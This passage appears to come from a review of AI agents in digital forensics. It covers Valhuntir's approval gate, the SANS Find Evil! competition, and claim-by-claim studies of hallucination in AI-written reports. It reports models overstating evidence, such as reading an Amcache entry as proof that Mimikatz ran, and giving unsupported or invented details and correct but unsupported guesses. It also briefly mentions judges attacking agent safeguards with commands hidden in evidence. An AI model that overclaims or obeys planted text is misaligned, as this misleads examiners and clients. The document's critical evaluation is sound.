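The report generator uses only approved findings. It compares them with the stored signatures and adds an alert to the report if a finding lacks a signature or its text has changed since approval. The examiner can ask for a full report, a one- or two-page executive briefing, a timeline or several other formats. When the examiner requests the report through the model, the generator passes the approved material to the model, which writes the narrative sections.

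Those sections are new model output. The signatures protect the findings but not the prose the model writes around them, and AppliedIR describes no second approval for that prose. Executives may read only the briefing, so the examiner has to check it against the approved findings before anyone sends it out.

### An Amcache entry that names Mimikatz

Suppose the company in the jmorris case fears the intruder moved from the remote-access server to a workstation. An examiner named Alice receives a copy of the workstation's Amcache, a file where Windows records information about programs on the computer. She registers the copy, and Valhuntir stores its hash. She asks the model to analyze the copy. The model runs AmcacheParser, a conventional program that turns the file into readable rows, and Valhuntir logs the run under an audit number.

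One row lists mimikatz.exe. Mimikatz is a tool for stealing passwords from Windows computers, and few office workers have an innocent reason to keep it. The model proposes a finding that the attacker ran Mimikatz to steal passwords, rates its confidence as high, and attaches the row.

The finding passes the gate because it has all the required fields, the audit number is in the log, the source file is in the register, and the row is genuine. Valhuntir assigns it to the MCP tier, the most trusted one. If the model also looked up Mimikatz in the reference library and in OpenCTI, the grounding score is STRONG. Both sources could confirm that attackers use Mimikatz to steal passwords, but neither contains information about what happened on this workstation.

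AppliedIR says an Amcache entry shows that a file was present, not that anyone ran it. If a finding cites only an Amcache entry to claim that someone ran a file, it can be traced to a source, but that source doesn't support it. Valhuntir's gate tests only whether a finding is traceable.

Valhuntir can prevent the error at two points. The first is when the model receives AmcacheParser's output. For 59 forensic tools, the platform adds notes on the tool's limits and on what its fields mean. The note for Amcache reads "Amcache entries indicate presence, not execution". The software repeats this note on every run, because a model can stop following instructions it received only once, at the start of a long session. The first three runs of a tool, and every tenth run after that, also include suggestions for other artifacts to check. The note can lead the model to write a more careful finding,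 but the gate does not check whether the finding agrees with it.

Alice's review is the later chance to correct the error. The form puts the observation beside the interpretation, so she can see that the observation mentions a file while the interpretation mentions an act. If she knows what Amcache records, or reads the note about it, she can correct the draft.

| Field | The model's draft | Alice's correction |
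|---|---|---|
| Observation | The workstation's Amcache contains an entry for mimikatz.exe. | No change |
| Interpretation | The attacker ran Mimikatz to steal passwords. | A file named mimikatz.exe was present on the workstation. The entry does not show that anyone ran it. |
| Confidence | High | High, for the file's presence only |
| Justification | The entry names a known password-stealing tool. | Amcache records presence. Nobody has yet examined records of execution. |

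Alice could also reject the draft for insufficient evidence, but she corrects it instead because the report might otherwise lose a fact that the client needs to know. She adds a search for evidence that the program ran to the case's list of open tasks.

Several artifacts could provide that evidence. When a program starts, Windows creates a Prefetch file to help it load faster the next time, so a Prefetch file for mimikatz.exe would be good evidence that it ran. Event 4688 in the Windows security log records that a process started and which account started it. If the team copied the computer's memory while the program was running, the copy might list it among the active processes.

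If Alice finds none of these, she still cannot report that nobody ran Mimikatz. The workstation may not have kept the relevant records, or the intruder may have deleted them. Valhuntir includes this point in one of the 15 reminders it rotates through its tool responses, along with an instruction for the model to record the gap explicitly.

A 4688 event for mimikatz.exe would support only part of the original sentence. Anyone can give a file that name, so Alice should compare the file's hash with those of known copies of Mimikatz. The event would connect the program to an account, perhaps jmorris, but not to a person. The company may have hired a security tester who used Mimikatz with permission. The program could also have started and then failed, so the claim about stolen passwords needs separate evidence, such as later logins to other accounts from the same workstation.

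The distinction is easy to miss, even in documentation that stresses it. AppliedIR's guide gives this example of a proper finding: AmcacheParser shows "Mimikatz installation at 14:32 UTC" with no corresponding Prefetch entry. The example is right to mention the missing Prefetch entry, but "installation" claims more than presence. The reader also needs to know which event happened at 14:32, a question that can matter a great deal, as the note with the obituary showed.

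A stricter gate could catch some of these errors automatically. AppliedIR has already written guidance on interpreting 53 kinds of artifact, and Valhuntir labels timeline events by type, including "execution". The software could reject an execution event whose only source is Amcache. This rule would work for claims that fit a fixed category, but it would miss the same claim in the free text of an interpretation, where the model might write that the attacker "deployed" or "used" the tool.

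The error can return even after Alice approves the corrected finding with her password. When asked to write an executive briefing, the model might change "a file named mimikatz.exe was present" to "the attacker used Mimikatz". The finding itself would be unchanged, so its signature would remain valid and the report generator would have no altered finding to flag.

### What the gate cannot establish

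An approval shows that somebody who knew Alice's password accepted the finding, but not that she read the artifact. In the portal, one key moves to the next finding, another approves it, and a single password entry commits all the decisions. The command-line version accepts several finding numbers at once. These shortcuts are convenient for an examiner who has done the reading, but they make it just as easy to approve 40 findings unread. That is a real danger, given what experiments have found about careless human review. Valhuntir could log whether she opened each source record, but even that would not prove she understood it.

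The analyst who directs the model can also approve its findings, even though she may have suggested the theory that the model then confirmed. AppliedIR's guide presents the platform as a way for one analyst to manage a team of AI agents. Examiners can export their findings for a colleague to merge into another copy of the case, which would help a laboratory organize a technical review, but the software does not require review by a second examiner.

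The gate also doesn't check whether the output of its tools is correct. Version 0.6.1 fixed a bug that wrongly flagged some short filenames as imitations of legitimate ones. In an earlier version, a finding based on such a flag could have had a complete chain back to the evidence file and still been wrong. To catch the error, the examiner would have had to check whether the filename really imitated anything. Evidence may also contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead the model, so the examiner must examine the artifact itself, not only the model's account of it.

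The gate cannot catch omissions, such as the help desk's password reset. The logs help somewhat because they record every tool run through the platform, so a reviewer can notice that nobody searched a particular log. They help less if the company never handed over the help desk's records, which would then appear in neither the evidence register nor the logs. AppliedIR makes each examiner responsible for ensuring that the findings are complete and accurate.

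SANS describes Valhuntir as maintaining "transparency, auditability, and accuracy". The logs and provenance tiers justify the first two claims, but accuracy depends much more on the examiner. The developer, AppliedIR, warns in its user guide that a bare request to "Find Evil" will probably produce hallucinations instead of useful results. This warning applies even with the platform's tiers, notes and reminders in place.

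To remedy this, AppliedIR's *Getting Started* tells the examiner to supervise the model more closely by choosing what it looks at, reviewing the findings at each stage and having it check in at every major decision. The guide says that too much autonomy leads to "cascading errors". In the Mimikatz case, an unsupervised model might treat the supposed password theft as established, look for accounts that the attacker could have used with those passwords, and interpret ordinary logins as further intrusions. Alice might then open the portal to find a dozen drafts, each with a valid audit number, that all depend on one misread Amcache entry.

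AppliedIR says it has tested the platform extensively, but its guide gives no error rates. To measure how much the gate helps, someone would have to run the same model with and without the gate on the same evidence, in a case with known answers, and count the false findings and omissions in each report.

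## Tests in incident response: Find Evil! and Google's incident summaries

SANS's public Find Evil! competition, held from 15 April to 15 June 2026, asked entrants to build agents that investigate a break-in without human help and trace every finding to its source. Ninety incident responders then ran the agents, attacked their safeguards and checked their findings. The competition produced far more test results than AppliedIR has published for Valhuntir, but SANS did not set out to measure how much requiring sources reduces errors.

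### Protocol SIFT, the starting point

Every entrant had to extend Protocol SIFT, the experimental SANS project built by Rob T. Lee, SANS's chief AI officer. As Lee explains in *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, it connects Claude Code to more than 200 forensic tools on the SIFT Workstation, a free toolkit that SANS maintains. The investigator types a request in ordinary language, and the model chooses the tools, runs them and reports the results. At the RSA security conference in 2026, Lee typed "find evil" and had an analysis of a computer's C drive 14 minutes and 27 seconds later.

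When SANS Institute (2026) launched the competition, it said the same work would take a human responder a week or longer. Its results page, *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone*, describes it as a day's work. SANS does not claim to have timed a person on the same drive, so the saving is a rough estimate.

Lee's main defense against hallucination is to have conventional programs produce the data and the model interpret it, as in Valhuntir. For example, the model may run a program that extracts readable text from a file and then interpret that text, but it may not "summarize" the file's raw bytes itself. If a command fails, the software makes the model read the error message and try another approach, until it succeeds or reports what is blocking it. The log records the prompt, the model version, the command and the raw output.

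Lee admits that these measures reduce hallucination but don't eliminate it. The model can still overstate its confidence, draw unsupported connections, or guess when a file format is unfamiliar. He tried the system with more than 40 students and reports that two-thirds reached findings meaningfully faster, but he doesn't say how many of those findings were correct. He also promises "court-admissible evidence" in his subtitle, while SANS Institute says that Protocol SIFT is not admissible in court.

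When SANS invited entries, it wrote that it was holding the competition because Protocol SIFT works but hallucinates more than the team would like. Its suggested projects included an agent with fewer hallucinated findings than Protocol SIFT and a benchmark for counting them, which the community didn't have. SANS did not publish a hallucination rate for Protocol SIFT, so nobody can say how much the winners improved on it.

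### What each entry had to contain

Mentra Talent Events' *FIND EVIL!* reproduces the call for entries. Each team had to submit eight items, including its code, a demonstration video, logs of the agent's tool runs, and an accuracy report covering false positives, missed artifacts and hallucinated claims. A team that omitted any item was eliminated.

SANS has described the central rule in two ways. According to the results page, entrants had to trace every finding to a specific artifact, file, offset (a position within a file or disk) or log entry. The call for entries required only that judges be able to trace a finding to the tool run that produced it. Under that second version, a reviewer in the jmorris case might have only the number of the run that read the remote-access server's log. If that run returned 50,000 rows, the reviewer would still have to find the row for 02:14.

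The call also distinguished instructions to the model from limits built into the code around it, which the entrants call a harness. A model may ignore an instruction to leave the evidence unchanged, but it cannot use a delete command that the harness doesn't offer. Teams that relied on instructions had to document what happened when the model didn't follow them.

Find Evil! aimed for a fully autonomous agent, and entries had to correct their own errors without human intervention. But the usual rule is that a person checks each finding before it enters a report. The competition therefore tested how well software can check a model's findings. The judges reviewed them afterward, with more time and more suspicion than a responder may have during an attack.

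### How the judges tested the agents

Although 4,413 people registered, SANS received only 291 entries, of which 123 met the submission requirements. The judges evaluated those 123 entries 1,775 times in total, or about 14 times each. They had to run the software because documentation alone earned no points.

They then attacked the safeguards, trying to make agents alter the evidence, open files outside the permitted folders or execute commands hidden in their input. Before SANS named the winners, judges reran the finalists' agents on evidence the teams had never seen and traced findings back to the raw artifacts. SANS Institute says claims nobody could regenerate did not count. Using unseen evidence was the best part of the design, because a team can tune an agent to a practice case until it gets everything right.

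However, the announcements give isolated results and a lot of praise. They don't report how many findings the judges traced in that round or what share were false. According to one of the speed claims, a judge reproduced a finalist's "zero-contradiction" result in under a minute from a fresh copy of the code. Since the winning agent needs about an hour for a single case, the judge probably recomputed a check on saved output rather than repeating an investigation, which would confirm the arithmetic but not the findings.

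Judges who give high marks for honesty can reward entrants only for disclosing the errors they have found. Cyber Triage's *DFIR AI 2026 Challenge Winners* describes this problem in a different competition. One submitter noticed that the AI had guessed at missing context and reached a wrong conclusion. The judges praised him for checking, but said they didn't know how many other submissions contained hallucinations that the submitters had missed.

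### What the winner found and missed

First prize went to Mulder, by Caleb Evans, an AI engineer with no background in security. Mulder first catalogs the evidence, extracts data from it and looks for connections between computers. Before writing the report, it searches for evidence against its own account. In this challenge phase, Mulder also checks for tools it could have used but didn't, and for sources it indexed but never cited. This check is one of the few automatic defenses against omissions, though it cannot reveal records that nobody collected.

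One judge, Luke Pearson, ran Mulder on his own test disk and reported that it identified 119 of 143 artifacts of compromise. That is 83%, which is impressive for an unattended program, but it missed 24. The effect on a report depends on which ones it missed. Further traces of an intrusion that Mulder had already described would matter little to the client, but without the attacker's first login, the report could give the wrong date of entry. Pearson's published remark covers only one disk and doesn't include the number of false findings.

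Evans publishes more informative results in *mulder*. He ran Mulder three times with each of several language models on a practice case about leaked data, for which NIST has published a 20-item answer key. The table gives the median for the three models he recommends.

| Model | Exact fact stated | Related evidence found | False positives | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 95% | 10% | 68–79 |
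| Kimi K3 | 35% | 90% | 20% | 52–70 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 75% | 20% | 60–63 |

With the best model, Mulder found evidence related to 19 of the 20 items on the answer key but stated only nine of them exactly, with the right serial number, filename, time or other detail. This is a good argument for treating its output as leads, because an examiner could have used the report to find almost everything on the answer key but would have had the precise answer less than half the time by copying its statements.

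The false positives are claims that the answer key contradicts. They appeared even though Mulder rejects any finding that does not cite a genuine tool run. The three models also used the same evidence, prompts and tools, but their scores differ widely. Three other models never stated more than 5% of the items exactly. So requiring a source does not determine accuracy, which depends heavily on the model.

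The scores warrant caution because Evans tested his own software, although he published every report and scorecard so that others can check them. The answer key is also public, so it may have been in the models' training data. The key covers only 20 items, so it can't be used to check other claims about the evidence, and an invented detail on another subject would not count as a false positive.

### Retractions and near-perfect scores

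The other winners' results in SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) are harder to compare because the teams used different tests. FindEvil, the fourth-placed agent, detected 98.6% of 552 simulated attacks on Linux systems, missing about eight. This measure, called recall, doesn't count false alarms, so an agent that called every event an attack would reach 100%.

Protocol SIFT++, in fifth place, matched the public answer key of a practice case called M57, with no missed or false findings. This is again a single case with a published solution. A judge's independent rerun produced a more useful result. The agent had earlier confirmed a rootkit, a type of malware that conceals itself, but on the rerun it withdrew the claim as a "symbol artifact", meaning a false signal. Its Skeptic component reruns the forensic tools and tries to refute each finding.

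TRUDI, which came second, was built by Trinity Harrison, an incident responder who had little experience with AI. One of its cases began with a briefing that contained planted indicators of an attack. TRUDI searched for them, found nothing and rejected the briefing. This check is valuable because a client's first account of an incident is often wrong, and a model might repeat it. Another finalist withdrew four of its own false positives after investigating them again.

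SANS Institute presents these retractions as the trait that judges rewarded most. They are encouraging, but in each case an agent had at first accepted an error. The rootkit claim had already passed the agent's checks and carried the label "confirmed". If nobody had rerun the tools, it could have gone to a client.

The competition's rules also make it hard to judge how common such corrections are. Every team's video had to include at least one self-correction, so teams had good reason to look for one. To know whether self-correction works in general, a tester would need to count the false findings an agent keeps and the true ones it withdraws. The second count matters because an agent that retracts findings too readily could seem trustworthy while dropping real evidence.

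### A conclusion that the records don't settle

*Digital Forensic Investigation Report* (2026), one of Mulder's sample reports, shows what can still go wrong when every finding has a source. It concerns a Windows workstation that accepted remote-desktop connections from the internet. On 16 November 2020, attackers at four outside addresses tried to guess its passwords. The report lists seven findings, all labeled as confirmed and none as inference, and calls its conclusion that the attackers did not get in a "definitive determination".

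The Windows security log, which records successful and failed logins, was missing for that day. The latest surviving copy ended ten days earlier. Mulder's output discloses the gap, as it should, but claims that the gap did not materially affect the conclusion. In place of the log, it relies on the last-login times in the Windows account database, which predate the attack, and on a copy of the computer's memory that contained no sign of an intruder.

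Someone copied the memory at about 02:36, but the last recorded password failure came at 02:50. The copy therefore can't show what happened in about the last 14 minutes of the attack, and the conclusion doesn't account for this gap.

The last-login times have a more serious problem. According to one passage, the account srl-h last logged in to the computer's previous Windows installation on 20 October. According to the next, it logged in there on 1 November, 42 minutes before someone reinstalled Windows. If both statements are true, the account database failed to record a login, and the lack of a record for 16 November proves much less than Mulder claims. If one is false, the report contains an error about the kind of record that its main conclusion depends on.

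The surviving records support a weaker statement than "zero were compromised", such as "we found no sign of a successful login, but the log that would best show one is missing." The attackers may well have failed, but an insurer or a regulator would read those two statements very differently.

Mulder also dismissed several odd email addresses because they belonged to the workstation's user, an employee named Fred Rocba. That is a sensible reason not to attribute them to the outside attackers, but it doesn't rule out that Rocba used those accounts to take company data. The report still states that no data left the computer. A reviewer who followed every link in the report could confirm who owned the addresses without considering whether Rocba had used them to take data.

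### Has the field solved fabrication?

On the competition's results page, SANS boldly concludes that the question has moved from whether anyone can stop an agent "fabricating evidence" to how deeply it can investigate, and calls this "a solved-problem milestone for the field". The August press release reports that almost all of the 123 agents blocked attempts to alter the systems under investigation, and its next paragraph begins "With fabrication effectively ruled out".

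Read-only access doesn't prevent an agent from making false statements about the evidence. The agent can't delete the 02:14 row from the server's log or add a new one, but it can still falsely report a login at 02:31. The judges' attacks on the safeguards mainly tested whether the disk was protected from tampering.

The better argument for SANS's claim is that the winning agents cannot record a finding without a real source. Mulder's gate prevents one type of fabrication, because if the model invents the number of a tool run, the software finds no such run in the log and rejects the finding. But the check Evans describes confirms only that the run exists, not that its output supports the finding. Valhuntir's gate doesn't check this either.

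Some entrants worked on that gap. In *Find Evil*, Vobbili argues that asking a language model to read more carefully does not help. He proposes having a conventional parser turn a huge tool output into structured records and leaving the model to reconcile the results, which gives it fewer chances to miscopy a line. *witness-cli* works with such records directly. In one example, it lists the fields in 57 process records from a single memory scan and counts how many records contain each field, since a field that appears in some records may be absent from the one that matters. Its documentation warns that the listing is "a map, not evidence".

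A program that compares a finding with records like these could catch an invented filename or time. Detecting an overstated conclusion is harder, because no field corresponds to the words "the attack failed". Mulder's sample report would probably match the records on most details and still overstate its conclusion.

The competition also did not compare the same agent with and without the source requirement, a test still missing for Valhuntir. The winners differ from Protocol SIFT in many ways, including their tools, prompts, number of phases and methods of self-correction, so even a measured improvement would have had several possible causes. Evans already has what he needs to run the test. He could disable the citation check, repeat his three runs per model on the NIST case and compare the false positives, preferably adding a case whose answers have never been public.

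I think the most defensible version of SANS's claim is that well-built agents can now be kept from altering evidence and from citing tool runs that never happened.

### Google's summaries and later tests

Before agents could run forensic tools by themselves, security teams used language models mainly for writing. In April 2024, Google described on its security blog how its incident responders had tried using a model to summarize security and privacy incidents. The model worked from the incident record the team had already compiled. Google gave security staff 50 summaries written by people and 50 by the model, without telling them which were which. The staff rated the model's summaries 10% higher, and drafting with the model took 51% less time. For updates to executives, Google reported a time saving of 53%.

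A responder had to accept, edit or discard each draft before it could become part of the incident record. Google also found that when an incident record contained very little text, the model made up most of the summary. Google therefore set the software not to run the model on records shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), and a person writes those summaries instead.

The blind ratings were a fair way to compare writing but are weaker evidence of accuracy, because a reader can prefer a clear, well-organized summary without knowing that one of its dates is wrong. The experiment also began after people had investigated the incidents, so a faithful summary would repeat any mistake they had made, such as misreading a log.

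In his June 2026 paper for SANS on agents in forensic triage, Blackard starts from a related limitation: many AI tools summarize an alert or offer one set of observations, but an investigation usually needs more than a static summary. An analyst who learns that jmorris logged in at 02:14 will want to know what the account did next, and each answer leads to another search.

*Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting* (2025), which Diana Kramer, Melinda Baeriswyl and Janosch Köpper presented at the Black Hat security conference, describes an agent for Timesketch, Google's open-source tool for studying timelines of events. The agent looks for signs of a break-in without a predefined list of attack signatures. Its developers tested it on 100 real compromised systems and report high recall and precision in finding and explaining the log records that belonged to each attack. Precision is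 the share of the selected records that belonged to the attack. The developers also built a panel where analysts can inspect the agent's findings, open the record behind an explanation, and disagree with it.

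## Checking AI-written forensic reports claim by claim

An answer key with 20 items, like the one NIST published for the leaked-data case, leaves most of a long report unchecked. A stricter test splits the whole report into single statements and compares each with the evidence. Das and colleagues split six AI-written reports on Android phones into 612 claims this way. The evidence contradicted or did not support 28% of the factual claims.

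Earlier research on AI-written forensic reports produced no such figure. In *ChatGPT, Llama, can you write my report?*, Michelet and Breitinger (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 2 small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer 36 prompts each. The models drafted parts of a report on two phones in a fictional case, the theft of the US Declaration of Independence. The researchers then read the drafts and judged how accurate and complete they were.

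GPT-3.5 wrote introductions and method descriptions that an examiner could use after correcting them, but one of its location summaries contained GPS coordinates that were not in the data. Llama did much worse. For one introduction, its only input was the prosecutor's request, which said that police had arrested both suspects in Lausanne and that one of them had been extradited to Iraq in March 2020. Llama wrote that Italian police had stolen the extradited man's phone and that he had been in Iraq until March 2020. It also wrote that it could find no evidence of illegal activity by either man, although it had been given no data from the phones.

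Michelet and Breitinger warned examiners not to rely on such models, because the errors could lead to false allegations. They also thought examiners could probably write the methodology section themselves in less time than it would take to correct Llama's. Both models are now very old, so the study is a poor guide to current error rates. Michelet and Breitinger called for a formal evaluation of more texts, which could be done by scoring each claim.

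### Two phones and a fixed set of evidence

Das and colleagues used a public dataset from an Android 13 phone and an old LG phone that belonged to one of the researchers. For each case, they fixed the set of evidence before any model generated text.

In the public case, a conventional program extracted the phone's data. The researchers chose 26 artifacts whose origin they could verify and turned them into 2,192 records, each with its own identifier. They then made 702 decisions about which fields could support a fact and what the timestamps meant. Deciding on timestamps in advance is a sensible precaution, since the investigators in the arson case misread a note's creation date. The researchers also listed 27 facts that a report on the case should contain, all limited to the calling and messaging service Google Voice. They kept this list for scoring and did not show it to the models.

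The LG case had only 65 rows of evidence, and the researchers authorized no reportable facts from them. They designed it as a stress test to see whether a model would still report facts when none were authorized.

In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 235B each wrote one report on each phone. The prompt required them to use only the supplied evidence, give references, avoid unsupported interpretation and state limitations where the evidence was insufficient. They had no access to tools or the internet. The conditions were favorable because people had already found the relevant records and settled what the fields meant, so the models only had to write up the findings.

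### Five labels and seven formulas

The researchers split each report into atomic claims, each asserting one checkable fact. For example, "The account jmorris logged in at 02:14 from a Singapore address" would become separate claims about the time and the location. They compared every claim with the fixed evidence and gave it one of five labels. The examples in this table apply the researchers' definitions to the jmorris login.

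| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (S) | The evidence supports the factual content. | "The server accepted a login to jmorris at 02:14." |
| Unsupported (U) | The evidence is insufficient but does not conflict with the claim. | "The person who logged in was working from home." |
| Contradicted (C) | The evidence contains an incompatible value or state. | "The server rejected the login." |
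| Overstated or incomplete (O) | The claim is partly supported but goes too far or omits a necessary qualification. | "Jane Morris logged in at 02:14." |
| Excluded (X) | The text makes no factual claim about the case. | "This section presents the results." |

When several labels could apply to a claim, it received the first applicable one in this order: excluded, contradicted, overstated, supported, unsupported. A claim with one correct detail and one contradicted detail therefore counted as contradicted.

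The final count was 424 supported, 163 unsupported, 4 contradicted, 4 overstated and 17 excluded. The rates leave out the excluded text, so their denominator is N = S + U + C + O = 595.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding rate | S / N | 424 / 595 = 71.3% |
| Unsupported rate | U / N | 163 / 595 = 27.4% |
| Contradiction rate | C / N | 4 / 595 = 0.7% |
| Hallucination rate | (U + C) / N | 167 / 595 = 28.1% |
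| Overclaim rate | O / N | 4 / 595 = 0.7% |
| Citation validity | Valid citations / required citations | From 0% to 88.9%, depending on the model |
| Fact recall | Authorized facts recovered / authorized facts | 27 / 27 for every model |

Citation validity and fact recall apply only to the public case, because the LG case had no authorized facts to recover or cite.

Nearly all of the 167 claims counted as hallucinations were unsupported by the evidence rather than contradicted by it, so the 28% hallucination rate does not mean that 28% of the claims were false. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true of the phone or its owner, but they still did not belong in a forensic report because an examiner could not have defended them from the evidence.

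The overclaim rate, four claims out of 595, probably understates how often the models went beyond their evidence. Das and colleagues labeled a claim unsupported if it added an interpretation that the evidence did not establish, so the 163 unsupported claims probably include many conclusions stronger than the artifacts justified. The researchers observed that the models often turned technical records into claims that the evidence could not support.

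### Complete recall with broken citations

In the public case, all three reports contained every fact on the researchers' list. Their other scores were very different.

| Model | Claims | Supported | Unsupported or contradicted | Valid citations | Facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 203 | 156 | 46 | 168 of 189 | 27 of 27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 202 | 175 | 26 | 145 of 189 | 27 of 27 |
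| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 85 | 56 | 0 of 135 | 27 of 27 |

Like any recall score, fact recall does not fall when a report makes false or unsupported claims. A supervisor who knew the case and checked Llama's report for the important facts would have found them all, but the report also contained 56 claims that the evidence did not support.

Perfect recall is also a limited result, because the researchers checked for omissions only against their 27 facts, not against everything that the 2,192 records could have shown. They had selected the evidence themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a model would miss an event, such as a help desk's password reset, that was recorded in a log nobody had thought to supply.

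A claim could count as supported without a valid citation because the researchers judged the two separately. They compared each claim with the whole evidence set, whatever source the model had cited. Llama made 85 supported claims without one valid citation. An examiner would have had to search the records again to confirm those claims, which removes much of the benefit of having a draft.

Some invalid citations are more serious than others. Das and colleagues distinguish a reference that points to a real record with the wrong identifier or format from one that points to evidence outside the set, but they do not say how many of Llama's 135 failures were of each kind. If the model repeated one formatting mistake, a small program might repair most of them, but a person would have to check whether claims that cite nonexistent records had any basis.

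Gemini had the opposite problem, with 168 valid citations but only 156 supported claims. If each required citation belonged to a different claim, at least 12 claims had a valid citation but lacked support. Valhuntir's gate checks that a source exists, so those claims would have passed that check.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research questions, examined 4,649 citations to real publications and found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Scientific papers are much harder to summarize than database rows, so these percentages should not be applied to phone reports, but they make it unlikely that checking whether sources exist will catch most bad citations.

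A reviewer who learns from another record that a claim is true can also judge its citation too generously. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, forbids this by requiring separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. A citation that does not support the claim by itself fails, even if other sources support the claim. Forensic reviewers could do the same. If the cited row does not support the sentence but another row does, the examiner should change the citation before signing.

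### A phone with nothing to report

The human reference report on the LG phone correctly stated that the evidence supported no reportable findings. The three models instead produced 65 claims. The researchers excluded 17 that had no factual substance. Of the remaining 48, eight were supported, 38 were unsupported, one was contradicted and one was overstated. The hallucination rate was 81%, compared with 23% in the public case.

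The case had no reportable facts, so the eight supported claims were presumably correct descriptions of the evidence that didn't amount to findings. An accurate statement about the phone's software version would be a claim of this kind.

For an examiner correcting a draft report, the number of false leads matters at least as much as their share of the claims. Llama produced 20 claims on the LG phone, of which 17 were excluded and the other three were unsupported, so its hallucination rate was 100%. Qwen made 20 unsupported claims and one contradicted claim, but its rate was lower, at 84%, because it also made four supported ones. An examiner would still much rather correct Llama's draft, which had three false leads compared with Qwen's 21.

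Das and colleagues caution against comparing the two cases directly because the rules on what could be reported differed, and they do not present the LG phone as typical casework. But laboratories receive devices with nothing relevant on them, and an innocent owner depends on the report stating this. A forensic laboratory could let a model draft findings only after an examiner has marked at least one record as reportable, just as Google does not use its model on nearly empty incident records.

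### How certain are the labels?

Three doctoral researchers trained in digital forensics and cybersecurity, all of whom co-wrote the study, labeled the claims, rechecked them and resolved disputes. Their original and second assessments agreed on 494 of the 612 claims, or 81%. For the other 118, they recorded a decision before revealing the competing labels and reasons.

Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because most claims ended up with the same label. If both assessments used the labels in roughly their final proportions, they would have agreed on about 55% of the claims by chance alone. Agreement of 81% is respectable, but it leaves uncertainty about the hallucination rate. For example, if 30 of the disputed claims had ended up as supported instead of unsupported, the rate would have been 23%.

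The effect on a report would depend on which labels the assessors confused, which the study does not report. A dispute between "unsupported" and "overstated" hardly matters to an examiner, who would have to change the sentence either way, but one between "supported" and "unsupported" determines whether the sentence stays. Examiners also disagree about evidence when no AI is involved.

It helped the researchers that they had already interpreted the fields and timestamps in their records and that the claims came as a numbered list. An ordinary technical reviewer usually has to check paragraphs under a deadline, using evidence that only one other person has examined. Das and colleagues did not measure how long their checking took, so a laboratory cannot use the study to decide whether drafting with a model and checking every claim is quicker than writing the report by hand.

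### Identifiers that lead back to a database row

Checking claims one by one would be faster if every item came with a reliable reference to its location in the evidence. Khatiwala, Addai and Xu (2026) tried this in *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model*, using a Samsung phone image from Cellebrite's forensic competitions, for which solutions were available.

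Before a model sees the data, the software gives each database row a fixed identifier. It computes a hash from the phone's identifier, the file path and the database name, keeps the first eight characters, and adds the table name and row number. For example, row 42 of the messages table in a WhatsApp database gets the identifier 788492af_messages_42. A copy of the same database in another folder gets a different identifier, so an examiner can tell which copy a value came from.

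GPT-4 then reads the rows and extracts items such as names, email addresses, times and web searches. It cleans up damaged values and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10. Values rated below 5 should not pass to the next stage. The software merges items that share an identifier into one record, then connects the records in a knowledge graph, a network that might link an email address to the app that used it. The researchers checked each stage against the competition's solutions and expert analysis.

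GPT-4 extracted 42 items from 2,000 rows, and 40 of them were correct. After merging, 24 of 26 records were correct, as were 68 of the 72 links in the graph. These are good results for a model that was already old in 2026, though the sample is small and comes from one phone.

The wrong links are more informative than the averages. GPT-4 linked one timestamp to Twitter although the data lacked the details needed to connect them, and it linked an email address to Twitter with no log to corroborate the connection. Two of the five links between an email address and an app were wrong. All 26 links involving a Google search were correct, which raised the overall score. Linking a search to its own time or browser is easy, but the errors came in deciding which app an address belonged to, which takes inference.

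Fixed identifiers do not prevent false links, because the identifiers at both ends can still point to genuine rows. Khatiwala and colleagues found the false links by comparing the graph with the ground truth. In a real case, an examiner would have to look for other records to confirm each link.

Two of the study's perfect scores deserve less weight. It reports 100% recall, but the formula assumes the model missed nothing, so the figure does not measure omissions. It also reports 100% adherence to the chain of custody because every item kept its identifier, which helps trace data but does not replace a custody log.

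One example shows why somebody should also compare the cleaned value with the original row. The raw data contain the address heisenbergercarro@gmail.com, but the cleaned version, given a confidence of 10, is heisenbergcarro@gmail.com, with two letters missing. The paper gives the extracted address with those letters intact elsewhere, so this may only be a misprint. If the model did drop them, the identifier would still lead to the correct row, but an investigator could request account records for the wrong person. A program could catch the change by searching for the cleaned value in the original row.

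### Correct guesses

A model can also reach the right answer without having the evidence for it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logs from AI agents that carried out tasks in a simulated bank. In one case, an agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and recorded that it had relied on an input labeled "in-3". An investigator can see from the log that the account number appeared in the bill, but needs the table that matches labels to records to establish that "in-3" refers to the bill. Without the table, the investigator should report that the evidence does not settle what "in-3" refers to.

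The researchers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which records the agents had cited. Of 64 cases, 28 could be settled only with the table.

| Model | Table supplied? | Supported answer | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 2 | 26, of which 22 were correct guesses |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 |
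| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21, of which 12 were correct guesses |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 |

An ordinary accuracy test would have counted Sonnet's 22 correct guesses as correct answers. But an examiner who repeated one of them in court could not explain how she knew which record the agent had cited. Asking another model would not have helped much, since in 11 cases both models made the same correct but unsupported assertion. This supports Barnhart's objection to treating agreement among language models as validation.

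Supplying the table helped a great deal, but across all 64 cases each model still gave 15 answers that the evidence did not justify. A simple program that matched values and looked up labels got every case right, including those where the correct response was to decline to answer. For questions this narrow, a laboratory should use such a program instead of a model. The program cannot judge whether a login was suspicious or what a message meant. Yun and colleagues also tested only one simulated environment, without human investigators.

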